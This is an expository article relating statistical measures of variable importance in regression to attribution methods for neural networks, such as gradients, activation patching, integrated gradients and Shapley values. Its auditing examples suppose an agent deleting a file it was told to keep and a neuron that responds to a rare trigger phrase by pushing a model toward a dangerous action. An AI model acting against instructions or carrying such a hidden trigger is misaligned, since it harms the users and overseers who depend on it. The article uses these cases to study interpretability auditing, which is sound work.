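# Relative importance in regression and the attribution of neural network behaviour

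## What regression importance and neural attribution measure

Relative importance is the problem of saying how much each of several variables contributes to a regression, an equation that statisticians fit to data to predict one quantity from others. *The Importance of Variable Importance* (Coleman, 2022) traces the first measure to work by Sewall Wright in 1921, and researchers in psychology, ecology, economics and marketing have proposed many more since. Attribution is the corresponding problem of assigning parts of a neural network's output, or of a behaviour that recurs over many inputs, to the network's inputs or internal parts. The two fields share several formulas. In both, "important" has more than one meaning, and the meanings can rank the same variables differently. *Variable importance in regression models* (Grömping, 2015) reviewed the statistical measures and found no convincing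 theoretical basis for them, though some seemed useful for a crude assessment where a good theory of the subject is missing.

### Linear regression and correlated predictors

A linear regression has the form

$$Y = \beta_0 + \beta_1 X_1 + \dots + \beta_p X_p + \varepsilon .$$

Here $Y$ is the outcome, the $X$'s are the predictors, and $\varepsilon$ is the error the predictors do not account for. The coefficient $\beta_j$ is the expected change in $Y$ when $X_j$ rises by one unit and the other predictors stay fixed. Analysts usually estimate the coefficients by least squares, which minimizes the sum of squared errors. Explained variance, or R², is the share of the outcome's variance that the fitted equation accounts for. It is 0 if the equation predicts no better than the average outcome and 1 if it predicts perfectly.

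With uncorrelated predictors, R² splits cleanly into one piece per predictor. Correlation spoils this. For two predictors, Grömping (2007), in *Estimators of Relative Importance in Linear Regression Based on Variance Decomposition*, writes the variance of the outcome as

$$\beta_1^2 v_1 + \beta_2^2 v_2 + 2\beta_1\beta_2\sqrt{v_1 v_2}\,\rho + \sigma^2 ,$$

where $v_1$ and $v_2$ are the predictors' variances, $\rho$ is their correlation and $\sigma^2$ is the variance of the error. The term with $\rho$ belongs to both predictors at once. Suppose both coefficients and both variances equal 1 and the correlation is 0.5. The explained variance is then 3, and the shared term supplies 1 of it. As the only predictor in the equation, $X_1$ explains 2.25. Added after $X_2$, it explains just 0.75. Both figures are correct, for the same predictor in the same population.

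### The parts of a language model

A language model splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and computes a score (a logit) for every token that might come next. Before attributing anything, an auditor has to reduce these scores to one number, the metric. A common choice is the difference between the logits of two candidate answers, such as "Rome" and "Paris". The metric takes the place of $Y$, but it comes from the model rather than the world, and it has no error term because the input and the weights (the numbers fixed in training) determine it.

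Input tokens are the closest equivalent to regression predictors. An auditor may also want to attribute an output to a step in a transcript, meaning a passage of the model's written reasoning or a record of its tool use. The model reads each step as input, but it also wrote that step based on earlier ones and wrote later steps based on it. An auditor can therefore remove a step in two ways. If the auditor keeps the later text unchanged, the change in the final output shows how much that output depends on the step directly. If the model rewrites the later text, the change also includes the effect of whatever the step led the model to write.

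A model's components can also receive attributions. Attention heads move information between token positions. MLP layers, made up of many neurons, transform the information at each position. Sparse autoencoder features are patterns that a separately trained network extracts from the model's internal numbers. A component's activation is the number or vector it produces on a given input. Zhang, Han and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Unified Attribution in Explainable AI, Data-Centric AI, and Mechanistic Interpretability*, also include training examples among the things that can receive attributions. They argue that researchers attribute to inputs, training data and components with the same few techniques: perturbation, gradients and linear approximation.

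### Gradients, ablation and patching

The gradient is the rate at which the metric changes when an input or activation changes by a very small amount. One backward pass, as used in training, gives the gradients for all components. In ablation, the auditor makes a large change instead, replacing an activation with zero, its average over a dataset or some other value, and then recomputes the output.

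Activation patching replaces an activation with its value from a run on a different input. *How to use and interpret activation patching* (Heimersheim and Nanda, 2024) explains it with a model that completes "The Colosseum is in" with "Rome". The experimenter runs the model on "The Louvre is in" and saves the activations, then runs it on the Colosseum prompt once for each component, overwriting that component's activation with the saved one. If the logits shift from "Rome" towards "Paris", the component carries information about the landmark. Setting the activation to zero would disturb everything it encodes, including the language of the sentence, whereas the Louvre prompt changes only the landmark. Patching from the Italian "Il Colosseo è dentro" would change only the language and so locate the components that carry information about it.

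Patching results can also depend on the direction of the swap. *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models* (2023) describes putting a clean activation into a run on a corrupted prompt, which tests whether the component is sufficient to restore the behaviour. Putting a corrupted activation into a clean run tests whether the component is necessary.

Each patch needs its own run, so the cost grows with the number of components and prompts. Attribution patching is the cheap substitute. If $M(a)$ is the metric as a function of one component's activation $a$, and $\delta$ is the change that the patch would make, then

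$$\text{true effect} = M(a+\delta) - M(a), \qquad \text{estimate} = \nabla M(a)\cdot\delta .$$

The estimate extends the slope at $a$ in a straight line. With $M(a)=a^2$, $a=1$ and $\delta=1$, the true effect is 3 but the estimate is 2, because the slope increases between $a=1$ and $a=2$. Zhang and Wang (2026), in *When Attribution Patching Lies*, found that in language models most of this error comes from the later layers' response to the patch. Curvature measured through the whole network was 2 to 66 times the curvature at the component itself, and the two were almost uncorrelated, so inspecting a component in isolation does not reveal whether its estimate is bad. The error can also be concentrated in a few components. In a small GPT-2 experiment by Zhang, Zheng and Wang (2026), in *Correcting Attribution Patching with a Few Exact Measurements*, four components accounted for 80% of the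 total error. Kramár, Lieberum and colleagues (2024), in *AtP*, identified two kinds of failure that produce false negatives, which are components that matter but receive small scores. An auditor who uses attribution patching to decide which components to examine more closely may miss these.

### Three senses of importance

In his 1982 book *Interpreting and Using Regression*, the political scientist Christopher Achen distinguished three senses of predictor importance. According to Grömping, theoretical importance is how much the outcome responds to a unit change in the predictor, and the raw coefficient measures it if the predictor has a natural scale. Level importance is the predictor's contribution to the average outcome, calculated as the coefficient times the predictor's mean. Dispersion importance concerns the predictor's contribution to the variation of the outcome. Achen proposed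 measuring it with the standardized coefficient, which is $\beta_j$ times the ratio of the standard deviation of $X_j$ to that of $Y$, though he doubted that dispersion is usually what people want to know about. Many later statisticians are interested in dispersion importance and measure it by dividing R² among the predictors.

An invented example shows how much the senses of importance can differ. Suppose a school finds that exam marks equal 2 times the number of lessons attended plus 5 times the hours of private tuition, plus error. Pupils attend 30 lessons on average, with a standard deviation of 1, and have 2 hours of tuition on average, with a standard deviation of 3. The two predictors are uncorrelated, and marks have a standard deviation of 20. Lessons then contribute 60 points to the average mark of 70, and tuition contributes 10. But the standardized coefficients are 0.1 for lessons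 and 0.75 for tuition, so lessons account for 1% of the variance in marks and tuition for 56%. Lessons account for so little of the variance because nearly all pupils attend nearly every lesson.

A further distinction is independent of Achen's. *Feature Importance* (Verdinelli and Wasserman, 2023) separates a predictor's importance in the process that generated the data (population importance) from its importance in one particular fitted model (algorithmic importance), and both from causal importance, which concerns what would have happened had the predictor been different. Suppose two thermometers always give the same reading. A forecaster can discard either one without losing accuracy, so each has zero population importance when importance is measured by the loss from dropping a predictor. A given forecasting model may still put all its weight on one thermometer and fail completely if that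 one breaks. Neural attribution almost always measures algorithmic importance, because the auditor wants to know what a particular model relies on. Much of the regression literature, including *Feature Importance*, is about population importance.

### Counterparts, and where they come apart

The usual regression measures each have a recognizable relative among neural methods.

| Regression | Neural network | Main mismatch |
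|---|---|---|
| Raw coefficient | Gradient | A coefficient is the same for every input; a gradient varies with the input |
| Coefficient times mean | Gradient times input | The regression terms and the intercept add up to the mean outcome; the network terms need not add up to the output |
| Loss of R² on removal | Ablation effect | Removal usually means refitting; ablation keeps the weights |
| LMG | Shapley attribution | LMG divides variance in a population; a Shapley attribution usually divides one prediction |

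Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, call the gradient the natural analogue of a coefficient but show that it can fail. In their example, a tiny network's output rises from 0 to 1 as its input goes from 0 to 1, then stays at 1 for larger inputs. At an input of 2 the gradient is zero, even though raising the input from 0 to 2 changes the output from 0 to 1. This cannot happen in a linear regression, but statisticians recognise the problem in nonlinear models. *Average Predictive Comparisons for Models* defines its measure as the change in expected outcome between two values of an input, divided by the difference between those values, and points out that this is not the derivative.

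A regression coefficient describes the effect of changing one predictor while the others stay fixed, but changing a component in an early layer also changes later components. The gradient and ordinary patching both include these later effects. Path patching is closer to a coefficient because the replacement reaches only one chosen target component.

Gradient times input is also zero wherever the network's output is flat. In the same tiny network, an input of 2 gives an output of 1 but an attribution of 2 × 0 = 0. Sundararajan and colleagues fix this with integrated gradients, which average the gradient along a straight line from a baseline input to the actual one and multiply by the distance between them. From a baseline of 0, the average gradient is ½ and the distance is 2, so the attribution is 1, which correctly matches the output. In a linear regression the slope never changes, so the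 averaging is unnecessary.

Achen's level importance also concerns the mean, while gradient times input concerns one case. *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions* (Lundberg and Lee, 2017) includes a version for single cases. For a linear model with independent inputs, it gives each input its coefficient times its distance from the average. A pupil with 31 lessons and no tuition has a predicted mark of 62, which is 8 below the average, and the attributions are +2 for lessons and −10 for tuition. Multiplying coefficients by raw values would have given 62 and 0. Both pairs are correct, but the first is measured from the average and the second from zero. Attribution patching similarly multiplies a gradient by a difference, with the second prompt as the starting point.

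Ablation resembles dropping a predictor from a regression, since both measure a leave-one-out effect, the change when one part is removed and the rest remain. Dropping a predictor from a least-squares fit never raises R² on the data used for fitting, but ablating a component can raise or lower a logit difference, because some components shift the logits away from the answer the model gives.

LMG, named after Lindeman, Merenda and Gold, averages the explained variance that a predictor adds across all orders in which the predictors could enter the equation. It is the Shapley value of R², which applies a rule from game theory for dividing a joint payoff. Neural Shapley attributions take the same average but commonly use a different value function, which assigns a value to each subset of inputs. In Lundberg and Lee's method, SHAP, that value is the expected prediction when only those inputs are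 known. Coleman therefore lists SHAP among measures of level and LMG among measures of dispersion. LMG shares are never negative and add up to R², while SHAP values can be positive or negative and add up to the difference between one prediction and the average prediction. This difference is due more to convention than to mathematics. Verdinelli and Wasserman use prediction error as the value function, and the Shapley value becomes a weighted average of leave-one-out losses over smaller models. An auditor could do the same with a network's errors over a set of prompts.

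### Intervening on the network

Someone who runs a regression on observational data cannot control how the predictors are correlated, and the fitted equation does not reveal what causes what. Grömping (2007) draws two causal diagrams that imply the same regression. In the first, $X_1$ influences two other predictors, and all its influence on the outcome passes through them. In the second, $X_1$ is only a by-product of $X_2$ and has no influence on the outcome. The coefficient of $X_1$ is zero in both, so the regression cannot show whether changing $X_1$ would change the outcome. Grömping interprets LMG's tendency to even out the shares of correlated predictors as a precaution against this uncertainty.

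An auditor with access to a network's activations needs the precaution much less. The order of computation is known, and the auditor can set a component's activation and watch what follows. *Understanding Reasoning in Thinking Language Models via Steering Vectors* (2025) writes the patching effect with the "do" of causal inference, which marks a variable that someone has set and not merely observed:

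$$\Delta L = L(x_{\text{clean}} \mid \text{do}(a = a_{\text{patch}})) - L(x_{\text{clean}}) .$$

This means experiments can test a component's importance, at least inside the model, but the result still depends on which prompts are compared. Heimersheim and Nanda compare "Angela Merkel is the leader of" with "Joe Biden is the leader of". Patching between these prompts identifies components that handle the person. A component that represents "the answer will be a country" is unrelated to the difference between the prompts, so it scores zero, even if the model needs it to produce the answer.

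### Refitting or keeping the weights

To find the loss of R² on removing a predictor, an analyst ordinarily drops it and estimates the regression again, and the remaining coefficients adjust. Ablation leaves every weight as it was. The two operations give different numbers even in the simplest regression. Replace $X_1$ by its mean and keep the old coefficients, and the expected squared error rises by $\beta_1^2 v_1$. Drop $X_1$ and refit, and it rises by $\beta_1^2 v_1(1-\rho^2)$. With unit coefficients and variances as before:

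| Correlation between $X_1$ and $X_2$ | Rise in error, old coefficients kept | Rise in error, refitted |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 0.5 | 1 | 0.75 |
| 0.9 | 1 | 0.19 |

In the last row, refitting without $X_1$ raises the coefficient on $X_2$ from 1 to 1.9, and $X_2$ replaces most of what $X_1$ contributed to the prediction. The refitted figure therefore shows whether the outcome can be predicted well without the variable, which is the population question. The figure without refitting shows how much the existing equation depends on the variable, which is the algorithmic question.

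Statistics has tools of the second kind as well. For random forests, which combine many decision trees, Coleman describes a measure of how much worse the existing trees predict after one predictor's values are shuffled. Lundberg and Lee describe the same shift among Shapley methods. Shapley regression values require a new model for every subset of inputs, while later methods keep one model and fill in the absent inputs with sampled values. This was partly to save computation, since Verdinelli and Wasserman warn that accurate Shapley values can take thousands of refits even for ordinary regressions. An audit has a better reason to keep the same model, because retraining a language model without some component would produce a different network from the one that gave the output under investigation.

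Ablating a component changes the input to later layers, so their outputs can change even though their weights are fixed. Some of these layers partly compensate for the missing component (self-repair), which means an ablation can understate what the component does in the intact network.

### One output or many

R² describes a population, so it has no value for a single pupil, and a predictor that never varies cannot contribute to it. But an audit often tries to explain one event, such as an agent deleting a file it had been told to keep. Suppose the same instruction was in the prompt of every run. Like the lessons in the school example, it would account for none of the variance across runs. An auditor who ranked causes by their share of variance would therefore put it last, even though removing it from this run might change the output completely.

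The two kinds of question are connected. Dropping a predictor changes the prediction for a single case by some signed amount. Verdinelli and Wasserman's population measure squares that amount and averages the squares over all cases. In the school example with uncorrelated predictors, the pupil with 31 lessons gets +2 for lessons, and the squares of these contributions average 4 over all pupils, which is 1% of the variance of 400. The average alone is not enough to recover any one pupil's contribution.

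Averages of signed effects can also mislead. A component that raises the metric by 2 on half the prompts and lowers it by 2 on the other half has a mean effect of zero, even though it changes the metric on every prompt.

Effects on a single output are also harder to estimate with little compute. Zhang and colleagues correct attribution patching with a limited number of exact patches. For average effects over many prompts of a factual-recall task, corrections learned from other prompts of the same task cut the error by 75% to 79% compared with uncorrected averages. Within single prompts, where the exact patches must come from the prompt itself, the gain was at most 26%. The percentages are not directly comparable, because the models and components differed and the single-prompt baseline was stricter, using the same amount of compute to exactly patch the highest-scoring components. But the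 larger gain required similar prompts, which an auditor with one strange transcript may not have. With only one prompt to analyse, though, the auditor can exactly patch a short list of components using a manageable amount of compute.

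## Units, scale and the choice of a zero point

The coefficient of height in a regression grows a hundredfold if the analyst switches from centimetres to metres. An equation that predicts an extra 0.9 kilograms of weight per centimetre predicts an extra 90 kilograms per metre, and its predictions and R² stay the same. Gelman (2007), in *Scaling regression inputs by dividing by two standard deviations*, gives a real example, a regression of the logarithm of men's earnings on height. The slope is 0.024 with height in inches, 0.00096 in millimetres and 1549 in miles. Anyone who ranks predictors by raw coefficients can therefore move height to the top or the bottom of the list by changing its unit.

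The problem is worse for the activations inside a neural network, because nothing outside the network fixes their scale and an auditor has no familiar unit, such as inches or miles, to use by default.

### Raw and standardized coefficients

The usual remedy is the standardized coefficient, $\beta_j s_j / s_Y$, where $s$ is the standard deviation. Changing the units of a predictor from centimetres to metres multiplies $\beta_j$ by 100 and divides $s_j$ by 100, so the product doesn't change.

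But the standard deviation depends on the sample, so a standardized coefficient can change even when the relationship between the variables does not. King (1986), in *How Not to Lie with Statistics*, fits a line to three observations with $X$ = 2, 4, 4 and $Y$ = 5, 5, 6. The slope is 0.25 and the standardized coefficient is 0.50. King then adds a fourth observation, with $X$ = 20 and $Y$ = 9.5, which lies exactly on the line. The slope is still 0.25, but the standardized coefficient rises to 0.98 because $X$ now varies much more.

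Objections to standardized regression coefficients go back at least to 1961, according to the University of Virginia Library's *The Shortcomings of Standardized Regression Coefficients*. In epidemiology, Greenland, Schlesselman and Criqui (1986), in *The fallacy of employing standardized regression coefficients and correlations*, objected to using either as a measure of effect. Suppose a drug lowers blood pressure by 2 points per milligram in two hospitals, and blood pressure has a standard deviation of 10 in both. If doses have a standard deviation of 1 milligram in the first hospital and 4 in the second, the standardized coefficients have sizes 0.2 and 0.8, even though the drug is equally potent in both.

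King also denies that standardizing makes unlike predictors comparable. In an invented regression, each apple eaten per week reduces visits to the doctor by 1.5 a year and each orange by 0.25, so apples have the larger effect per piece of fruit. If an apple costs 50 cents and an orange 5 cents, oranges have the larger effect per dollar, with 5 fewer visits compared with 3 for apples. Both comparisons make sense because each uses a common unit. A third predictor, a rating from 1 to 10 of how beneficial people think doctors are, has a coefficient of 2, but it has no common unit with fruit, and dividing everything by standard deviations does not create one.

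Achen defended the raw coefficient for predictors with a natural scale, and King quotes his verdict on standardizing: "To replace the unmeasurable by the unmeaningful is not progress." This defence is weaker for the many predictors, such as attitudes, that have no natural scale. King accepts standardizing some of these, one at a time and with a stated reason.

Gelman is more favourable to routine standardizing, because readers compare coefficients whatever statisticians advise, and the usual alternative is to keep whatever units the data file contains. Gelman divides numeric predictors by two standard deviations to make their coefficients comparable with those of yes/no predictors. An evenly split variable coded 0 or 1 has a standard deviation of 0.5, so going from 0 to 1 is a change of two standard deviations. In a regression of Americans' party identification, the raw coefficient was −0.98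 for being black and 0.49 for parents' party. Rescaling raised the coefficient for parents' party to 1.66 and left the other at −0.98. Gelman offers this method as a starting point and concedes that it doesn't solve the problems of causality or of comparison between datasets.

Much of this disagreement is about which of Achen's two kinds of importance to measure, theoretical or dispersion. King wants to measure theoretical importance, and the predictor's spread distorts that measure, though it is a proper part of dispersion importance.

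### Correlated predictors need a different standard deviation

Johan Bring's objection, published in 1994, applies even within a single sample. A coefficient holds the other predictors fixed, but the ordinary standard deviation describes how much a predictor varies while the others vary too. Hess, in *Which variables have the biggest effect?*, works through Bring's correction, which replaces $s_j$ with the spread that remains once the other predictors are known. Apart from a small adjustment for sample size, this is

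$$s_j\sqrt{1-R_j^2},$$

where $R_j^2$ is the explained variance from a regression of $X_j$ on the other predictors.

The correction can reverse a ranking. Suppose three predictors each have a standard deviation of 1, $X_1$ and $X_2$ have a correlation of 0.9, and $X_3$ is uncorrelated with both. Let the coefficient be 1 for $X_1$ and 0.6 for $X_3$. The usual standardized coefficient ranks $X_1$ above $X_3$. But once $X_2$ is known, $X_1$ has a standard deviation of only 0.44, so its corrected score is 0.44 and it ranks below $X_3$, which still scores 0.6. The usual score for $X_1$ is based on a one-unit rise at a fixed $X_2$, as if that were typical, but such a rise is rare in this population.

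Hess shows that the corrected ranking always matches the ranking by t-statistic, which is the coefficient divided by its standard error. The square of the corrected score, before dividing by the outcome's spread, is $\beta_j^2 v_j(1-R_j^2)$, which is the leave-one-out effect with refitting. Near-duplicate predictors, like the two thermometers, therefore both score close to zero. Grömping sides with Bring against the ordinary version, arguing that its standard deviation is artificial and suits neither theoretical importance nor influence on the outcome's variation.

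### Changing units inside a network

Many networks contain neurons that apply the ReLU function, which keeps positive numbers and replaces negative ones with zero. Such a neuron computes $a=\max(0,\,w\cdot x+b)$ and passes $a\,u$ to the next layer, where $u$ is the vector of its outgoing weights. Multiply $w$ and $b$ by a positive number $s$. Since $\max(0,sz)=s\max(0,z)$, the activation becomes $sa$. Now divide the outgoing weights by $s$. The next layer receives

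$$(sa)\,(u/s)=a\,u,$$

exactly as before, and the network gives the same output on every input. This is the switch from metres to centimetres, carried out on a neuron.

The variance of the activation, however, has grown by a factor of $s^2$. The squared length of the outgoing weights has shrunk by the same factor, so

$$\mathrm{Var}(sa)\,\lVert u/s\rVert^2=\mathrm{Var}(a)\,\lVert u\rVert^2 .$$

In regression, $\beta^2 v$ survives a change of units for the same reason. Other quantities behave as follows.

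| Quantity for one neuron | After rescaling by $s$ | Regression counterpart |
|---|---|---|
| Activation variance | Multiplied by $s^2$ | Variance of the predictor |
| Gradient with respect to the activation | Divided by $s$ | Raw coefficient |
| Gradient times a change in activation | Unchanged | Coefficient times a change in the predictor |
| Variance times squared outgoing weights | Unchanged | $\beta^2 v$ |

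Asiaee (2026), in *Causal Mechanism Reduction*, tested the practical consequence for pruning, the removal of parts of a network to make it smaller. One existing method removes the neurons whose activations vary least. Asiaee rescaled the 256 neurons in the last hidden layer of a small image classifier by random factors between 0.01 and 100, adjusted the outgoing weights to compensate, and used the method to select which half to keep. The overlap between the selections before and after rescaling was 0.35, measured as the number of neurons selected both times divided by the number selected at least once. Two random halves would overlap by about a third. Selecting neurons by variance times squared outgoing weight gave the same set every time.

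Being unaffected by rescaling doesn't make a score good at picking neurons. On networks that Asiaee did not rescale, the invariant score and plain variance performed almost equally. With three quarters of the units kept, the classifier pruned using the invariant score agreed with the original on 85.8% of tests that swapped activations between inputs, compared with 85.0% for the one pruned using variance. In a separate experiment on a vision transformer, ten rounds of further training brought every pruned model, even those with randomly chosen units removed, within 0.7 percentage points of the original accuracy.

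### An audit of gradient rankings

Attention heads allow a similar rescaling. How much one position attends to another depends on the product of a query vector computed at the first and a key vector computed at the second. Multiplying the query weights by $c$ and dividing the key weights by $c$ leaves this product unchanged. *Same Function, Different Gradients* (Kim, 2026) uses this rescaling to test the common practice of ranking heads by the size of the gradient with respect to their weights.

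If the gradient sizes for the query and key weights are $g_Q$ and $g_K$, the rescaling changes them to $g_Q/c$ and $c\,g_K$. The head's combined score is then

$$S(c)=\sqrt{g_Q^2/c^2+c^2 g_K^2}.$$

This score has a minimum of $\sqrt{2g_Qg_K}$ and no maximum. If head A has gradient sizes 1 and 1, and head B has 3 and 3, their scores are 1.4 and 4.2. Setting $c=10$ for head A raises its score to 10, above head B's, although neither head's behaviour changes.

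Kim proves that this works for any number of heads and any ordering, provided that the gradients are nonzero and each head can be rescaled independently. Every head can reach any score above its own minimum, so we can choose a different target score for each head, all above the largest minimum and in any order, and solve for each $c$. In models where several query heads share one set of keys, the result applies to the groups of heads.

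The theorem's practical importance depends on how much moderate rescaling changes the head rankings in trained models. Kim ran 66 audits on individual attention layers of models trained for GLUE, a set of language-understanding tasks, and first confirmed in each audit that rescaling had not changed the predictions. In the median audit, only one of the three top-ranked heads stayed in the top three after rescaling, and in some audits none did. The median was also one in three for GPT-2-medium and GPT-2-large.

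The most striking case is a sentiment classifier built on ELECTRA. Kim ranked its heads by gradient size before and after rescaling the weights, and each time pruned the lowest 15%, or 22 heads. The two lists of pruned heads differed in four heads. The model pruned using the rescaled weights reached 94.84% accuracy, while the one pruned using the original weights reached 50.92%, about chance. Using the scale set by training did not make the original ranking more reliable.

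Kim chose the scaling factors, and the paired weights in real models are less unbalanced. Across eight public models, balancing them took factors of only 0.84 to 1.08. Milder rescaling also changed the rankings less. In 324 audits of one sentiment model, the average overlap was 0.79 under mild rescaling and 0.51 under aggressive rescaling. Still, a mild rescaling of a different pair of weights led to pruned models that scored 17.9 percentage points apart on a paraphrase-detection task. Engineers also rescale weights when they compress a model to lower numerical precision, so an auditor who receives a compressed model may get a different gradient ranking from someone who examined the original.

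### Which attributions are immune

Gradients with respect to the input pass the test, since two networks that compute the same function of the input also have the same derivative. Sundararajan and colleagues made this requirement an axiom, implementation invariance, and showed that two earlier attribution methods, DeepLIFT and layer-wise relevance propagation, violate it. In language models, the input tokens are not numbers, so researchers usually take the gradient with respect to each token's embedding, the vector that the model looks up for it. Embeddings are learned weights, so rescaling them and undoing the change in later layers would alter those gradients even though the model would still compute the same function of the tokens.

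Removing a whole head and measuring the change in output is also unaffected by rescaling. In all 66 of Kim's audits, this ablation picked the same top three heads before and after rescaling. Activation patching is unaffected because the saved activation and the one it replaces are both in the new units. Attribution patching does not change either, because the gradient shrinks by a factor of $s$ while the difference between the two activations grows by the same factor, leaving their product the same. An experiment that adds noise of a fixed size to each activation would give results that depend on the units, since the same noise is large for one neuron and negligible for another.

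Two fixes to the gradient ranking need little computation and worked in every audit. One multiplies the size of each block of weights by the size of its gradient, so the scaling factors cancel. The other rescales every query-key pair to equal size before taking gradients. Kim notes that the second fix guarantees the same result for both versions of the model, but the heads it identifies may still be the wrong ones to remove.

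### Standardizing does not fix the axes

Dividing every activation by its standard deviation handles separate changes of units, but not rotations, which mix coordinates together and which a network may also allow. The running vector that a transformer passes from layer to layer can often be rotated without changing the output, provided the surrounding weights are adjusted to compensate.

Suppose such a vector has two uncorrelated coordinates with variances 9 and 1, and the output equals the first. The first coordinate then has importance 9 by $\beta^2v$, and the second has 0. If the axes are rotated by 45 degrees, each new coordinate has variance 5, and the output is their sum divided by $\sqrt2$. Each now has importance 2.5, and the remaining 4 is in the shared term because the new coordinates have a correlation of 0.8. Dividing by standard deviations would not undo this, because the rotation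 has made the predictors correlated and so created the problem of dividing credit between them.

Karasan (2026), in *Representation Measurements Under Function-Preserving Reparameterizations*, found that the choice of axes affected the results of a working measurement. The method uses a model's activations on a retrieved passage to decide whether the passage contains the evidence needed to answer a question. To choose how many directions to keep, it compares the variances along the main directions of the data with those in a shuffled copy. Rotating the axes leaves the main variances unchanged but alters the variance of each coordinate, which affects the shuffled copy. Across five models and 75 transformations, the median share of decisions that changed was 26%. Without a transformation, rerunning the procedure with new random shuffles changed none of 1,200 decisions. Scores that don't depend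 on the choice of axes stayed the same and separated passages with and without the evidence about as well.

Individual neurons are better defined than individual coordinates of the running vector, because rotating a group of ReLU neurons would generally change what the network computes. When a component does depend on the choice of axes, the effect of ablating it depends on that choice too. Kim shows this for low-rank adapters, which are small trained additions to a model that consist of two thin matrices multiplied together. The same adapter can be factored in many ways, and deleting "the third coordinate" can change the product by an arbitrarily large amount, depending on the factoring.

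### Where zero lies

Level importance, the coefficient times the predictor's mean, is unaffected by units. *In the quest for economic significance* (Holgersson, Norman and Tavassoli, 2013) applies it to the logarithm of income among poor Mexican children. The coefficient for weekly working hours is 0.0103, about thirty times the coefficient for family income, 0.00034. But family income averages 1,257 and hours average 43, so the two contribute almost equally to the mean outcome, with 8.1% from family income and 8.3% from hours.

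Level importance does depend on the zero point. In the same data, age has a coefficient of 0.154 and an average of 15.8, and it contributes 45.9% of the mean. Counting age from 6, the youngest in the sample, cuts that share to 28% without changing the coefficient or any prediction, because the constant in the equation increases to make up the difference. Working hours have a true zero, so their total contribution is meaningful, whereas the total contribution of a temperature would depend on whether it was measured in Celsius or kelvin.

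Moving the zero point can reverse the sign of a coefficient. Gelman's party regression includes the product of income and political ideology, so the effect of income varies with ideology. On the original scales, the coefficient for income is −0.43, which is the effect of income at an ideology of 0, a value outside the scale of 1 to 7. After Gelman moved each zero to the average, the coefficient was +0.41.

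Gradient times input has the same dependence, and data preparation can change its zero without anyone noticing. Suppose an engineer replaces an input $x$ with $z=(x-m)/d$ and the network makes the same predictions as before. If the gradient with respect to $x$ was $g$, the gradient with respect to $z$ is $dg$, and

$$dg\times\frac{x-m}{d}=g\,(x-m).$$

The scale $d$ cancels, but the new zero $m$ does not. Standardizing an input puts $m$ at its mean, while rescaling it to run from 0 to 1 puts $m$ at its minimum. Similarly, if changing an input from "no" to "yes" raises the output by 1, then "no" receives an attribution of 0 under a 0/1 coding and −½ under a −1/+1 coding.

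Koenen and Wright (2024), in *Toward Understanding the Disagreement Problem in Neural Network Feature Attribution*, studied scaling and coding in simulations with known true effects. In one, they trained a network on an outcome that included a predictor with coefficient 1 and mean 2. That predictor contributes 2 on average if measured from zero, but nothing on average if measured from its mean, in which case a value of exactly 2 gets no attribution. They argue that much of the reported disagreement between attribution methods comes from such differences in reference point, not from some methods being worse. On COMPAS, a criminal-justice dataset, several methods disagreed about which inputs mattered most in individual cases, even though their scores for each input rose and fell together across cases. A shifted baseline would produce this pattern in a linear model, because it adds a constant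 to each input's scores.

### The baseline in integrated gradients

Integrated gradients require the auditor to state the zero point openly. For input $x$ and baseline $x'$, the attribution to input $i$ is

$$(x_i-x_i')\int_0^1\frac{\partial F\big(x'+\alpha(x-x')\big)}{\partial x_i}\,d\alpha .$$

The attributions always add up to $F(x)-F(x')$, a property called completeness. They add up for every baseline, so completeness can't help anyone choose one.

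Sundararajan and colleagues suggested a black image as the baseline for vision models and a vector of zeros for text. Lundstrom, Huang and Razaviyayn (2022), in *A Rigorous Study of Integrated Gradients Method*, point out that with a black baseline, a black pixel gets zero attribution whatever the network does with it, because $x_i-x_i'$ is zero. The black pixels of a blackbird would get no attribution even if the classifier recognized the bird by its colour. Researchers have also tried averaging over a black and a white baseline, using a blurred copy of the image, and using real training images. These alternatives change what the input is compared with, but they still require a comparison.

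The axioms narrow the choice of method less than the original paper claimed. Sundararajan and colleagues borrowed a cost-sharing theorem from economics and concluded that only methods that follow paths from baseline to input satisfy their axioms. Lundstrom and colleagues showed that this conclusion was false as stated, because costs in the economic setting never fall when demand rises, whereas a network's output can rise or fall as an input rises. They restored the result by adding an axiom about functions that never decrease. Even with that axiom, the credit each input receives depends on the path chosen. For example, if the output is the smaller of two inputs, the baseline is (0, 0) and the input is (1, 3), integrated gradients gives all the credit to the first input, while a Shapley-style average over the two orders of changing the inputs splits it equally.

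For text, a vector of zeros does not correspond to any word, so a comparison with it is hard to interpret. A second prompt is a clearer baseline. For the agent that deleted a file it had been told to keep, an auditor could compare the original prompt with one that omits the instruction, or with one that tells the agent to delete the file. The first comparison measures the effect of including the instruction, and the second measures the effect of telling the agent to keep the file rather than delete it.

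### Spread across prompts

Achen's preference for natural scales transfers fairly well to networks, though the natural scale is usually that of the output. Activations have no common unit, but the effects of patching two components can both be measured in logits, or in the probability that the agent deletes the file. The choice between logits and probabilities still matters when effects combine. With a shared unit, like price in King's fruit example, an auditor can compare the effects, provided that the auditor also states what change produced each one.

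Multiplying a neuron's effect per unit of activation by its standard deviation over a set of prompts also removes the arbitrary units. But it brings back King's objection, because the standard deviation depends on the choice of prompts. Suppose a neuron's activation is 10 on prompts that contain a rare trigger phrase and zero on all others, and each unit of activation adds 2 logits to a dangerous action. The neuron then adds 20 logits whenever the phrase appears. If one prompt in 10,000 contains the phrase, the standard deviation is 0.1 and the neuron's score is 0.2 logits. If the auditor builds a test set in which half the prompts contain it, the standard deviation is 5 and the score is 10 logits.

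Bring's objection also applies here if other neurons respond to the same phrase, because this neuron then varies much less once their activations are known. For regression, King advised keeping the strength of a relationship separate from the spread of the predictor. An auditor following that advice would report separately that this neuron has an effect of 20 logits when the phrase appears and that the phrase appears once in 10,000 prompts.

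## Dividing explained variance among correlated predictors

$\beta^2v$ does not depend on a predictor's units. Its values add up to the explained variance when the predictors are uncorrelated, but usually not when they are correlated. Statisticians have disagreed since 1960 about how to allocate the difference.

Take two predictors with variances of 1, so that the explained variance is $\beta_1^2+\beta_2^2+2\rho\beta_1\beta_2$. If $X_1$ enters the equation first, it explains $(\beta_1+\rho\beta_2)^2$. If it enters second, it adds $\beta_1^2(1-\rho^2)$. The difference between these figures is

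$$C=\rho^2(\beta_1^2+\beta_2^2)+2\rho\beta_1\beta_2 .$$

The same calculation for $X_2$ gives the same $C$. So the dispute is over a single amount, which goes to whichever predictor enters first.

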